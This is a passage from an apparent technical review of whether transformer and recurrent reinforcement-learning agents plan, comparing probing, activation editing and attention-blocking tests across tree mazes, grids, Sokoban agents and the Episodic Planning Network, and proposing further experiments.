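*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Darade and Thorat trained transformers to report the digit at position D in the base-B representation of a number N. One step of the usual formula divides N by B^D. Probes could read this quotient from the token for D with an R² of 0.96, so the network seemed to be following the formula.

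To find out what the output tokens took from the D token, Darade and Thorat ran the network on a second input, called a donor. They replaced the keys and values that the output tokens read from the D token with those from the donor. If the output tokens used the quotient, a donor with a different N or B should often have changed the answer, but it never did. When the donor had a different D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.8% of the time. The D token contained the quotient, but the output tokens used that token only to determine which digit to report.

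A similar experiment would work well in the tree. Suppose the agent is at a place X on the left-right path and the reward lies below X's left child. The experimenter can create donors by moving the reward and leaving the recorded walk unchanged. In the last layer, the query token then reads the memories of X from the donor instead of the original record.

| Reward's location in the donor | Predicted move at X |
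|---|---|
| Another place below the left child | Left |
| A place below the right child | Right |
| A place that is not below X | Parent |

If the agent makes the predicted moves, the memories of X control the choice. If it keeps going left in every case, the answer must have reached the query token in an earlier layer. A mixture of the two results would suggest that the agent uses both sources. The donor with the reward below the same child is a control because it changes the rest of the route without changing the next move.

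A more direct method is to edit the variable that a probe reads. Suppose a probe predicts v̂ = w · r + b from activity r, and the experimenter wants it to predict v′ instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

r′ = r + (v′ − v̂) w / ‖w‖²

To change a heading, the experimenter has to change its sine and cosine together. In the earlier example, turning the heading from 18° to 108° should make the agent go up instead of right, and turning it to 198° should make it go left. Random changes of the same size provide a control. If the agent turns as predicted after the heading changes but not after the random ones, it very likely uses the decoded heading to choose its moves.

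*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) used this kind of edit on transformers that solve a 2-by-2 Rubik's cube. Linear probes read the color of each square, and the edit replaced the network's representation of the current cube with one of a different cube. An edit counted as successful if the network then gave more probability to moves that were good for the substituted cube. Edits succeeded more often in networks that had also learned to predict the cube's state, which suggests that these networks relied more on that representation. The same measure suits the grid, where an edited heading often has two correct moves.

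A failed edit would be harder to interpret. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) studied networks that receive a list of a maze's connections and output the path to a target. Earlier attempts to change such networks' choices by editing their activity along directions found by linear probes had failed. The paper instead used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one network, each connection had a single feature. In another, each had two, one specific to it and one shared by all connections, which explains why an edit along a single probe direction could fail.

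Switching on the feature for an absent connection often made the networks follow a path that used that connection. Switching features off was less effective. In the network with two features per connection, switching on the specific one worked in 35% of cases, but switching features off always failed, because the test mazes had more connections than that network could handle. An experimenter who edits path marks should therefore try both adding and removing them, and should not conclude from one failed removal that the mark has no role.

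If the agent uses the tree strategy, certain edits of this kind should trap it in specific loops. If the experimenter removes the marks that send the agent right at A, the agent should follow the default and go up to R, where the remaining mark sends it back to A. It should keep moving between A and R without reaching D as long as the record and the edit stay the same. Adding a false mark at B should also trap the agent, because it would enter one of B's children, find no mark there and return to B. General damage to the network would make the agent choose badly in many ways, but it would be unlikely to produce these particular loops.

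## Judging whether work stored in memory is planning

If the strategy proposed for the tree is right, the agent does most of its work before it knows which state it will have to act from. Its memories already mark the path to the reward, and it uses the query token only to look up a mark. Fang and Rajan place their agents outside both traditional categories. The agents are not model-free in the usual sense, because they do not seem to rely on learned values, and they are not model-based, because they do not retrieve a path at decision time.

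The main objection is that producing the marks may itself be planning. Marking a place six steps from the reward may require joining recorded transitions backward from the goal within memory. A planner also uses recorded transitions to work out where actions lead, and that description fits about as well whether the work happens before or after the query.

### Planning that finishes before the decision

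Reinforcement learning researchers call such early work background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from decision-time planning by when the agent uses its model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to improve its behavior directly while it interacts with the environment, whereas in background planning it often uses the model to improve itself when it is not interacting. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also treat both as styles of model-based learning. They found that background planning does better in the classical versions, while modern decision-time planners match or beat it when the agent has to learn its model or transfer to a new task.

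*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a narrower definition that covers decision-time planning and explicitly excludes background planning. An agent that doesn't meet this definition can therefore still be a planner in the broader sense.

Dyna, which the first chapter introduced, is the best-known background planner. In its simplest version, the agent does three things after every real move:

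1. It applies the Q-learning update to that move.
2. It writes the move's result into a table, which serves as its model.
3. It picks recorded moves at random, reads their results from the table, and applies the same update to each.

In a standard test maze with 47 places, an agent that learns only from real moves needs about 25 trips to learn a near-optimal route. With 5 imagined moves per real move it needs about five trips, and with 50 it needs about three. Yet all of these agents choose their moves the same way, by comparing the stored values of the moves available from their current place.

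In a maze without randomness, Dyna's table is just a list of transitions, which is also what Fang and Rajan's memory tokens record. This supports the objection, but it also shows how broad the word "planning" can be, because Fang and Rajan's model-free baseline, a fully trained Q-learner, does essentially the same calculation as Dyna's third step. A more useful question is whether the network derives its marks from the recorded transitions, and so would produce different marks if the passages or the goal changed.

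### Value iteration and the marks in the tree

Value iteration is the classic way to plan for every place at once. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeats one update:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) (R(s′) + γVₙ(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each round looks one move ahead from every place and uses the previous round's values for what comes after. Take a corridor with four places, W, X, Y and G, where arriving at G gives a reward of 1 and ends the visit. With γ at 0.9, the values spread back from the goal:

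| Round | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After three rounds, an agent at W can see that X is the best place to go without considering Y or G.

The proposed marks in the tree are a simplified case of this calculation, with only moves to child nodes allowed and γ set to 1. In the previous chapter's small tree, where the reward is at D, the first round gives A a value of 1. The second gives the root R a value of 1, and B stays at 0. The values are now 1 on the left-right path and 0 at every other place above the bottom, which matches the marks. If the network fills in its marks by working back from the reward in this way, it is running a planning algorithm, although a probe designed to detect values that fade smoothly with distance would miss it.

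In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built the full value iteration algorithm into a neural network that receives an image of a maze. The network repeats the algorithm's update K times, and they chose K in proportion to the maze's size so that information about the goal could reach every place. The network plans by design, but to choose a move it reads only the action values at the agent's current place and nothing from the middle of the route.

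### A planner that receives the agent's position last

A closer relative of Fang and Rajan's agent is the Episodic Planning Network (EPN). Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, designed it for agents that have to reach one goal after another in an unfamiliar place. Each memory records a transition, and the network chooses a move in four steps:

1. It adds the current goal to every memory.
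2. It lets every memory attend to all the others, and repeats this several times with the same weights.
3. It adds the agent's current state to each resulting memory, processes each one separately, and combines them by taking the largest value of each feature.
4. A small policy network turns the result into a move.

The attention rounds in step 2 don't receive the agent's current state, so any route-finding they do must work for every place the agent could be. Ritter and colleagues intended this, and expected the rounds to produce something like a map of distances to the goal, from which a simple network could pick the best move.

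The EPN trained on street networks built from Google Street View images of small neighborhoods in European cities, then had to navigate a part of Paris that was absent from its training. It reached 28.7 goals on average in 200 steps. Earlier agents with a memory but no such attention rounds reached at most 14.5, and a recurrent agent without a separate memory reached 10.0. In the last third of each episode, after most of the exploration, the EPN performed 88% as well as an agent that knew the map and always took the shortest path. It did almost as well in neighborhoods with 7 or 9 intersections, although it had trained on ones with 5.

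Extra rounds of attention helped most in the larger neighborhoods, as we would expect if each round extends the planner's reach. To examine what the rounds compute, Ritter and colleagues froze a trained agent's weights and replaced its policy network with a decoder trained to estimate the distance from any state to any goal. After one round, the decoder was accurate only for states near the goal. Each further round, up to six, extended this accuracy outward, much like the values in the corridor, although the agent had trained with four rounds.

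This is good evidence of planning in the broad sense, mainly because of the street networks. Ritter and colleagues also tested the EPN on a 4-by-4 grid of symbols, where it found shortest paths after a few goals. However, an agent could solve an open grid by working out which direction to go. Direction alone is much less reliable in the street networks because streets connect irregularly. The decoding results alone would be weaker evidence, since a decoder can find distances that the agent does not use.

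Fang and Rajan's path test could easily miss this planner. Suppose the agent is at W in the corridor. After the attention rounds, the memory of the step from W to X can hold the distance from X to the goal. Blocking the later steps from reading the memory of X to Y should then change little, because information from it has already reached the memory of W to X. An experimenter would find no dependence on the middle of the route, even though the agent needed it to find the distance. Deleting the memory of X to Y before the attention rounds would reveal that dependence. No one has reported running either test on an EPN, so this is a prediction from its design.

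The EPN is also hard to classify by when its computation happens. It repeats its attention rounds at every move, after the agent reaches its current location, so chronologically it plans at decision time. But the rounds do not depend on that location, so under Fang and Rajan's definition they happen before the decision.

### Reasons to withhold the label

One reply to the objection is that the marks serve only one goal. Unlike a map, which can be used to reach any destination, marks that lead to D are useless to an agent that has to reach C. This is true, but it applies equally to the values that Dyna and value iteration produce. The important question is whether the agent can repeat the calculation for another goal. The EPN repeats it many times per episode, whereas Fang and Rajan's agent has one fixed reward per maze. Their agent does find marks for new rewards in new mazes, so the process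 is at least somewhat general.

The strong default in Fang and Rajan's tree, "go to the parent", is a better reason for doubt. Tamar and colleagues compared a planning network with a purely reactive one on a website organized as a tree of categories. The networks had to follow links to a page that matched a query. Planning barely helped when they started from the root, where the planning network succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the reactive one on 1,025. The difference was larger when they started from random pages, with 346 successes against 304 in 4,000 queries. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the reactive network sometimes failed to go back to the root and try another branch. In Fang and Rajan's tree, the default rule does this without any planning, so success off the left-right path is not evidence that the agent plans.

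The marks might also come from a shortcut simpler than joining transitions. When nearby places have similar codes, the agent could partly determine whether a memory is on the path by comparing the memory's codes with the reward's. If so, the resemblance to value iteration would be superficial.

The objection is weak for the grid. The proposed strategy there finds a direction from two positions, and nothing suggests that the network works outward from the goal through the places in between. Building the map may take many exchanges among the memories, but that is not planning. The question remains open for the tree, because the backward chain is still a conjecture based on when the marks become readable.

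### What a memory from before the reward can hold

The causal mask provides another test, because a memory recorded before the first reward cannot contain the goal's location. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit in their bandit networks, where the action probabilities after t pulls depend only on those t pulls. The EPN does not have this limit. Saparov and colleagues also trained their search networks without the mask, because each graph's connections appeared in random order and it helped to let every token attend to every other token.

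In the grid, Fang and Rajan's agent does as well at places it saw only before the reward as at other places, so it probably doesn't rely only on finished answers stored in memories of its current place. At least some of the computation involving the goal probably happens in later memories or in the query token's stream, and only computation in the memories could count as planning in advance.

The same limit should lead to mistakes in the tree. As the previous chapter explained, an agent that relies on marks should do worse at places on the left-right path that it has not revisited since finding the reward. At those places, it should wrongly default to going to the parent unless an earlier layer supplies the answer.

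Success at such places would be harder to interpret, because the agent could repeat its last exit, which in a tree leads toward the reward. It would not need a mark, a search or the goal's location, but it would have to identify its last exit without direct information about the order of its memories.

An experimenter can remove this cue by reordering the record. Without positional embeddings, changing the order of the memories changes only which ones can attend to which. One version would put the rewarded memory first, followed by the others in order of their distance from the goal, and the other would reverse this order. If the network marks the path in the memories, working outward from the reward, the agent should choose much better on the left-right path when the rewarded memory comes first. If the network searches in the query token's stream, the agent should do about equally well in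 both versions, since the query token can attend to every memory in either order. Because the network was trained on continuous walks, a second network trained on shuffled records would be a useful control.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

The table gives the predictions of three accounts. "Planning in advance" means that computation in the memories works outward from the goal before the query. "Search after the query" means that the model follows recorded transitions at the query token. "Shortcuts" means that the model relies on headings, similar codes or defaults.

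| Change | Planning in advance | Search after the query | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tree, let each memory read only itself and the reward | Fails on distant parts of the left-right path | Little change | Little change if codes are similar |
| Close a passage late in the record, in a maze with loops | Takes the old route from places it has not revisited | Takes a detour at once | Keeps heading for the goal |
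| Reveal the goal only with the query | Fails far from the goal unless it prepared for many goals | Little change | Little change in an open grid |
| Add walls to a large grid | Takes detours | Takes detours | Fails where the first move must lead away from the goal |
| Add layers | Reaches more distant goals | Reaches more distant goals | Little change |

Cutting attention among the memories is the most direct test of the conjectured chain. The cut should leave the link to the reward intact, because otherwise a shortcut based on similar codes would fail too. Repeating the test with uncorrelated codes would show whether the agent falls back on code similarity when it cannot join transitions. The same cut would be less informative in the grid, since the heading strategy also needs the memories to exchange information about positions. The experimenter would have to check that positions were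 still decodable before attributing mistakes to a missing plan.

Closing a passage late can test whether an agent plans in advance, because the causal mask prevents older memories from attending to newer ones. The tree has only one route to any goal, so the test needs a maze with loops that offer a detour. The experimenter adds a memory in which the agent tries the closed passage and stays where it is. Any plan stored in older memories remains out of date, but if the agent then walks on, its new memories of the places it revisits can take the closure into account. An agent that plans in advance should recover place by place as it revisits them, whereas one that searches after the query should recover everywhere at once. The experimenter would have to train the agent in mazes where passages sometimes close, and this training could itself teach the agent to search. The result would show which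 strategy such training produces, but would be weaker evidence about the original agent.

Moving the reward late in the record follows a similar logic, but it leaves two rewarded places in the record without directly showing which is current. A cleaner test would remove the reward from the record and give the goal's code with the query. The memories could then contain a general map, but not marks for one goal. If the agent still reached distant goals in the tree, it must have either combined the goal with its memories after the query arrived or already prepared routes to many possible goals. This change also requires a new network, because the original relies on finding the reward in its memories.

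Walls would show whether an agent in a grid can do more than follow a heading, but the grid must be large. Tamar and colleagues trained their planning network and two reactive networks on grids with random obstacles, and measured how often each reached the goal in new grids:

| Grid size | Planning network | Reactive networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% and 97.3% |
| 16 by 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% and 88.3% |
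| 28 by 28 | 97% | 74.2% and 76.6% |

On 8-by-8 grids, the reactive networks did almost as well as the planning network, so success in a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls would be weak evidence of planning. The share of correct moves would also be misleading, because on 28-by-28 grids one reactive network made fewer errors per move than the planning network (0.09 against 0.11) but completed far fewer journeys. Walls alone cannot show when an agent plans, so an agent that passes this test should then be tested with the late closure.

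A more graded test would be to train tree agents with different numbers of layers and plot their accuracy on the left-right path against the distance to the reward. If each layer extends the chain by one passage, adding a layer should move the drop in accuracy one step farther out. If the memories merge segments, the range could grow much faster, though it need not exactly double with each layer. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on searches of up to 12 steps, and it could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more. Its merges were often smaller than they could have been, probably because it had more layers than it needed. A more specific sign of stored work, found by Brinkmann and colleagues, is that damaging stored segments hurts performance only on routes too long for the final token to handle alone.

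If agents with more layers plan no farther ahead, their training could be at fault. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that small transformers learned hidden multi-step planning at depth 3 for most numbers of branches, but that their skill decayed rapidly as depth or branching increased. The networks that failed at greater depth had learned a local heuristic but not the complete algorithm. A tree agent that relies on its default might likewise have enough layers to plan but too weak a training signal to learn how.

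Sharing one set of weights across layers could reduce this problem. Tamar and colleagues' network did worse when each round had its own weights, especially with little training data. In 16-by-16 grids with a fifth of the data, separate weights lowered its success rate from 98.2% to 91.9%. Shared weights would also let an experimenter change the number of rounds in a single trained agent, as Ritter and colleagues did when they decoded distances. The experimenter could then test whether the same agent reaches farther with more computation.

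## Checking the tests against agents that plan

Fang and Rajan do not report trying their tests on an agent known to search. Their negative result is therefore hard to interpret, because tests that always missed planning would give the same result. Other groups have found planning in trained agents or built agents that plan, and their studies show which tests can detect planning and which can miss it.

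### Sokoban agents that form plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. Before each move, the network updates the three layers in turn, three times. It also keeps the contents of its memory from one move to the next. The network learns through model-free reinforcement learning and is not given a world model or a search procedure.

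Bush, Chung and colleagues examined such an agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They looked for plans in two variables defined for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never".

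Their linear probes used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. After training on 3,000 episodes, they predicted both variables much better on 1,000 new episodes than probes that used the board itself. This comparison is somewhat lenient because the board probes used only one square or a 3-by-3 patch, which left out the positions of boxes and targets elsewhere.

The predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues show examples in which routes grow forward from a box and backward from a target, and others in which the agent drops a blocked route for a longer one. These are selected examples, but a larger test supports them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of updates this gave it.

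The strongest evidence comes from editing the plans. The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed its activity at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the activity at a square, and w is the list of weights that a probe uses to recognize one answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

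| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits specified a direction only at the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. No experiment of this kind has been done on the headings and marks in Fang and Rajan's agents. The editing experiment has limits, though, because the 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected. The results for random weights also varied widely from one set to another, so some arbitrary disturbances must have diverted the agent quite often.

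### How far ahead the plans reach

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested another DRC on hard levels from a standard collection. A probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, not counting the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

Edits were less effective here. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases, and changing the agent's planned direction worked in only 7.1%. The agent often didn't follow edits that would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

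The gap between 7.1% and the 98.8% in Bush and colleagues' levels is a reason to interpret intervention scores cautiously. Bush and colleagues edited a stretch of the route, in levels that offered a good alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the activity at other squares still contained the old plan. The agent's own planned path also matters little while it is pushing a box, because the box's path then determines the move. Editing one mark in a tree maze could likewise have little effect on an agent that depends on its marks.

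Extra computing time improves the agent's play as well as its plans. Standing still for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In most of the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target too early.

The agent even gives itself extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when these loops began (an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments) and improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Waiting should not have removed so many if the loops were just mistakes.

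In the same study, the researchers looked for a representation of the value of each candidate plan and did not find one. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examines in a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing several plans.

### The circuit behind the plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) revised that conclusion by examining the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. In 59 of these 96 channels, which the researchers call path channels, high activity at a square generally means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. An experimenter can therefore read much of the plan without a probe.

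The network builds a route in four stages:

1. It activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.
4. Where two routes compete for a box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

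The fourth stage, which the 2024 study had failed to find, selects between competing plans. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

One test measured how much the agent relies on its stored plan by erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier updates and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

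The circuit also contains part of a transition model, because the weights that extend a route encode where each move leads. The activity partly resembles stored values, since information about whether a route is good or bad spreads along it, but it does not fade with distance as discounted values do. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. A probe for discounted values could easily fail on this agent, as it mostly did in Fang and Rajan's tree.

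The account is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels and analyzed only one network in detail, although they found the main mechanisms in four others. They also note that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% with the probe. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

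Fang and Rajan's path test might miss both this planner and the Episodic Planning Network. If an experimenter blanked out the middle of a box's route only during the last update before a push, the agent would probably still make the push, because the direction is already stored at the box's own square. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits along the route at every step, so the edits had time to spread.

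In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The teams had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper. On average, their reports recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at decoding and worse at interventions, and they missed the finding that the agent searches from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered less than 20% of the findings, and Du and Chung suspect that these systems chose early on to decode unsuitable variables. Chung co-authored the original paper, and the language models may have been trained on it, so this is not an independent discovery. It does illustrate how much a probing study depends on guessing the right variable.

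Sokoban agents do not learn new tasks in context. They see the whole board, and the rules are the same in every level, so their weights can store what every move does. The Sokoban studies show that model-free training can produce planning in a small recurrent network, but they do not show that in-context learners develop it.

### Agents that can choose to simulate

Some meta-RL agents come closer, because they adapt to new mazes with fixed weights. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on 4-by-4 mazes with changing walls and a hidden goal. After finding the goal, the agent reappears at random places and has to return to the goal as often as it can within 20 seconds.

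At each point, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a rollout, which takes 120. A rollout is therefore worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. In a rollout, the network samples up to eight moves from its own policy and predicts where they lead. It then receives these moves as input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal.

The trained agents used about 30% of their turns for rollouts, mostly early in a trip and far from the goal. To test whether the rollouts helped, Jensen and colleagues forced the agents to run a fixed number of them just after first finding the goal. The more rollouts the agents ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves they needed to return to the goal. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers ran the same rollouts but withheld the results, so most of the benefit came from the information rather than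 the extra computation. The agents also earned less reward when the researchers prevented rollouts, or kept the same number but shuffled their timing.

Another test measured how a single rollout affected the agent's next move. Starting from the same history, the researchers sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first move if that rollout had succeeded, and less likely if it had failed. The agent was therefore choosing actions by their predicted consequences, which is decision-time planning under every definition in this report.

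Jensen and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings from rats in a similar maze. Sequences of remembered places avoided walls and reached the goal more often than expected by chance. Fang and Rajan expect animals to recall mainly the two ends of a route, but these sequences pass through the places in between. However, the analysis counted only sequences of at least three adjacent places, so it cannot show how often rats recall the ends alone.

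Jensen and colleagues' agents essentially chose only how much to simulate. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a similar network also chose what to think about. In one task, the agent had to find the path with the largest total reward through a new branching graph. Before moving, it could query any state whose parent it had already queried, with a penalty for each query. A separate module returned the state's reward and connections.

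The agent learned to explore the most promising paths first, much like the standard method of best-first search. When a queried state had a high reward, the agent became more likely to choose that state and its parent. The effect on the parent appeared mainly when the reward was higher than the other child's, which resembles the maximum in value iteration. But a low reward did not make the agent less likely to choose the parent, so it was too optimistic to match value iteration.

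In another task, the agent had to judge an offer whose worth depended on walking around a loop of nine states. It learned to query the next state in the loop 97% of the time, although nothing forced it to simulate the walk in order. This result is less surprising because the queries were the agent's only source of the information it needed. The researchers had withheld each offer's rules from its input so that it could not memorize which offers to accept.

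Both studies gave their agents part of the machinery for planning:

| Study | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | The option of a rollout, its form and maximum length, the feedback from it, and training to predict the next place and the goal | The predictions themselves, when to run a rollout, and how to use its result |
| Chen, Callaway and colleagues | A module that answers queries, separate phases for planning and acting, and the rule that parents come before children | Which states to query, when to stop, and how to combine the answers |

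These agents are useful for checking behavioral tests because the experimenter can turn off their planning. They are less useful for checking tests of hidden activity, since each simulated step passes through a channel that the experimenter built and can observe. Neither study shows that a network would develop such a channel on its own.

### In-context agents with a planner attached

Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, added planning to transformers that learn in context. Their method, Distillation for In-Context Planning (DICP), trains one transformer to do two jobs. It predicts actions, as other in-context agents do, and it also predicts the reward, the next observation and the total reward still to come if the agent takes a given action. The loss adds the two together:

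L = L_imitation + λ L_dynamics

The number λ sets the weight of the predictions about the environment. One version uses the DPT's loss as its imitation term, so it learns from optimal actions, as Fang and Rajan's agents do.

At test time, an ordinary program uses the transformer to search:

1. It asks the transformer for candidate actions and for the predicted result of each.
2. It treats each predicted observation as real and asks for the next candidate actions and their results.
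3. It scores every path by its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted reward still to come, and keeps the best few.
4. After a set number of steps, it takes the first action of the best path and discards the rest.

The researchers tested this in Darkroom, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal, and in two variants, one where the agent must first find a key and one with scrambled controls. The program kept the ten best paths at each step. The versions with planning consistently outperformed those without it.

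Son and colleagues also trained a transformer to make the same predictions and then let it choose actions directly, without the search program. In the two environments where they tried this, it did about as well as transformers that had never learned to predict the environment. Its training and architecture were the same as those of the agent with the search program, so the difference in performance came from the search. Without the search program, the agent had a world model but did not use it to plan.

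Their robot experiments are weaker evidence for planning. In five tasks from the Meta-World collection, the best version with planning succeeded in 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 87% of tests, against 100%, 94%, 95%, 96% and 76% for the same design without planning. But the program looked only one action ahead, drawing ten candidate actions and taking the one with the highest predicted total reward. In the first chapter's small maze, this would mean comparing 10 for left with 5 for right, without predicting what happens at B or C. That is very close to comparing action values, so these gains do not show that a longer search helped.

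*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compresses several actions into a short code and runs a tree search over the codes that a transformer predicts. The agent matched or outperformed strong alternatives in simulated robot control, including tasks with hidden disturbances that it had to infer from recent experience. In this agent too, the search is a separate program, not something the transformer learned to do.

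### Predicting the future position of an agent

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim about agents with no planner. Rajan also co-authored this study. The agents have 512 recurrent units and forage in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 arena with a new layout in every episode. They see only the 9-by-11 grid of squares around them and have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators.

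The agents first explored widely and then returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred recently visited patches where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. A linear decoder could use an agent's activity to estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The researchers describe this as implicit planning.

The evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. An agent's future position is partly predictable from its current position and direction. These agents also often returned to their starting point, so a decoder could predict that an agent far from its start would soon be closer to it. The researchers compared the decoder with the average distance traveled, but that comparison does not rule out either explanation.

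Training also included a loss that trained the network to report its current position. Without it, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, so the decodable positions came from this loss rather than from reward alone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test whether editing a predicted position changed where the agent went. Their agents clearly use memory to choose destinations, but whether they work out routes is still unknown.

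### Which conditions might matter

The agents differ in almost every respect that could affect planning:

| Agents | Memory | Computation before a move | Task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Rajan | Recorded steps in the input | One pass through three layers | One goal in a new maze, where shortcuts work | Probes and blocked attention |
| Sokoban agents | Activity laid out like the board, kept between moves | Nine updates, added to the work of earlier moves | New levels with fixed rules and irreversible mistakes | Probes, edited plans and a partly known circuit |
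| Jensen and colleagues | 100 recurrent units | One update, plus any rollouts | New walls and goals under time pressure | Forced, blocked and shuffled rollouts |
| Chen, Callaway and colleagues | A recurrent network | As many queries as the agent will pay for | Rewards in a new graph | Choice of queries and their effect on preferences |
| Son and colleagues | Several episodes in the input | A prediction for every imagined step | New goals, controls or robot tasks | Performance with and without the search program |
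| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | 512 recurrent units | One update | Survival in large new arenas | Probes and choices of destination |

The Sokoban and maze results plausibly differ because the Sokoban agents have more time to compute. A Sokoban agent can start a plan on one move and improve it on the next, whereas Fang and Rajan's agents start over with each query and have only three layers to process it.

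Comparisons between Sokoban agents complicate this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues' main findings also held for a DRC with one layer and one update per move, so an agent does not need nine updates per move to form a plan. Both groups also found signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory of earlier moves, though Taufeeque and colleagues' results for it were weaker. Recurrence may make planning easier to learn without being necessary for it. In the mazes, Fang and Rajan's results changed little with six layers, but nobody has given their agents extra steps after the query arrives. An experimenter could do so by adding blank tokens after the query and training the network to answer at the last one.

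The consequences of a mistake may matter as much. A wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, and extra thinking helps mostly by preventing such pushes. A wrong turn in the tree wastes two moves, and "go to the parent" is right almost everywhere. Mazes with one-way doors would make mistakes harder to undo without changing the network. If the same transformer began to depend on the middle of the route after training in such mazes, the original tasks would probably be the reason it hadn't before.

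Sokoban agents learn from reward, while Fang and Rajan's learn from correct answers, but no study here isolates the effect of this difference. The DRC's layout may also help it plan. It has a place in its memory for every square, and its connections link neighboring squares, so it can extend a route anywhere on the board with the same small set of weights. A transformer has to learn from its memories which places are neighbors. The Episodic Planning Network shows that attention can support something like planning over recorded steps, but it differs from Fang and Rajan's agents in its mask, its repeated rounds and its many goals per episode.

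The comparison is confounded because both the agents and the tests differ. Researchers edited the Sokoban plans, whereas Fang and Rajan blocked attention, and no agent has been tested with both methods. A path channel stores a direction for each square on a route, and the marks proposed for the tree store a direction for each place on the way to the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call such a record a plan, while Fang and Rajan call it a cached computation. Only the Sokoban studies have evidence of how the network builds, prunes and uses that record.

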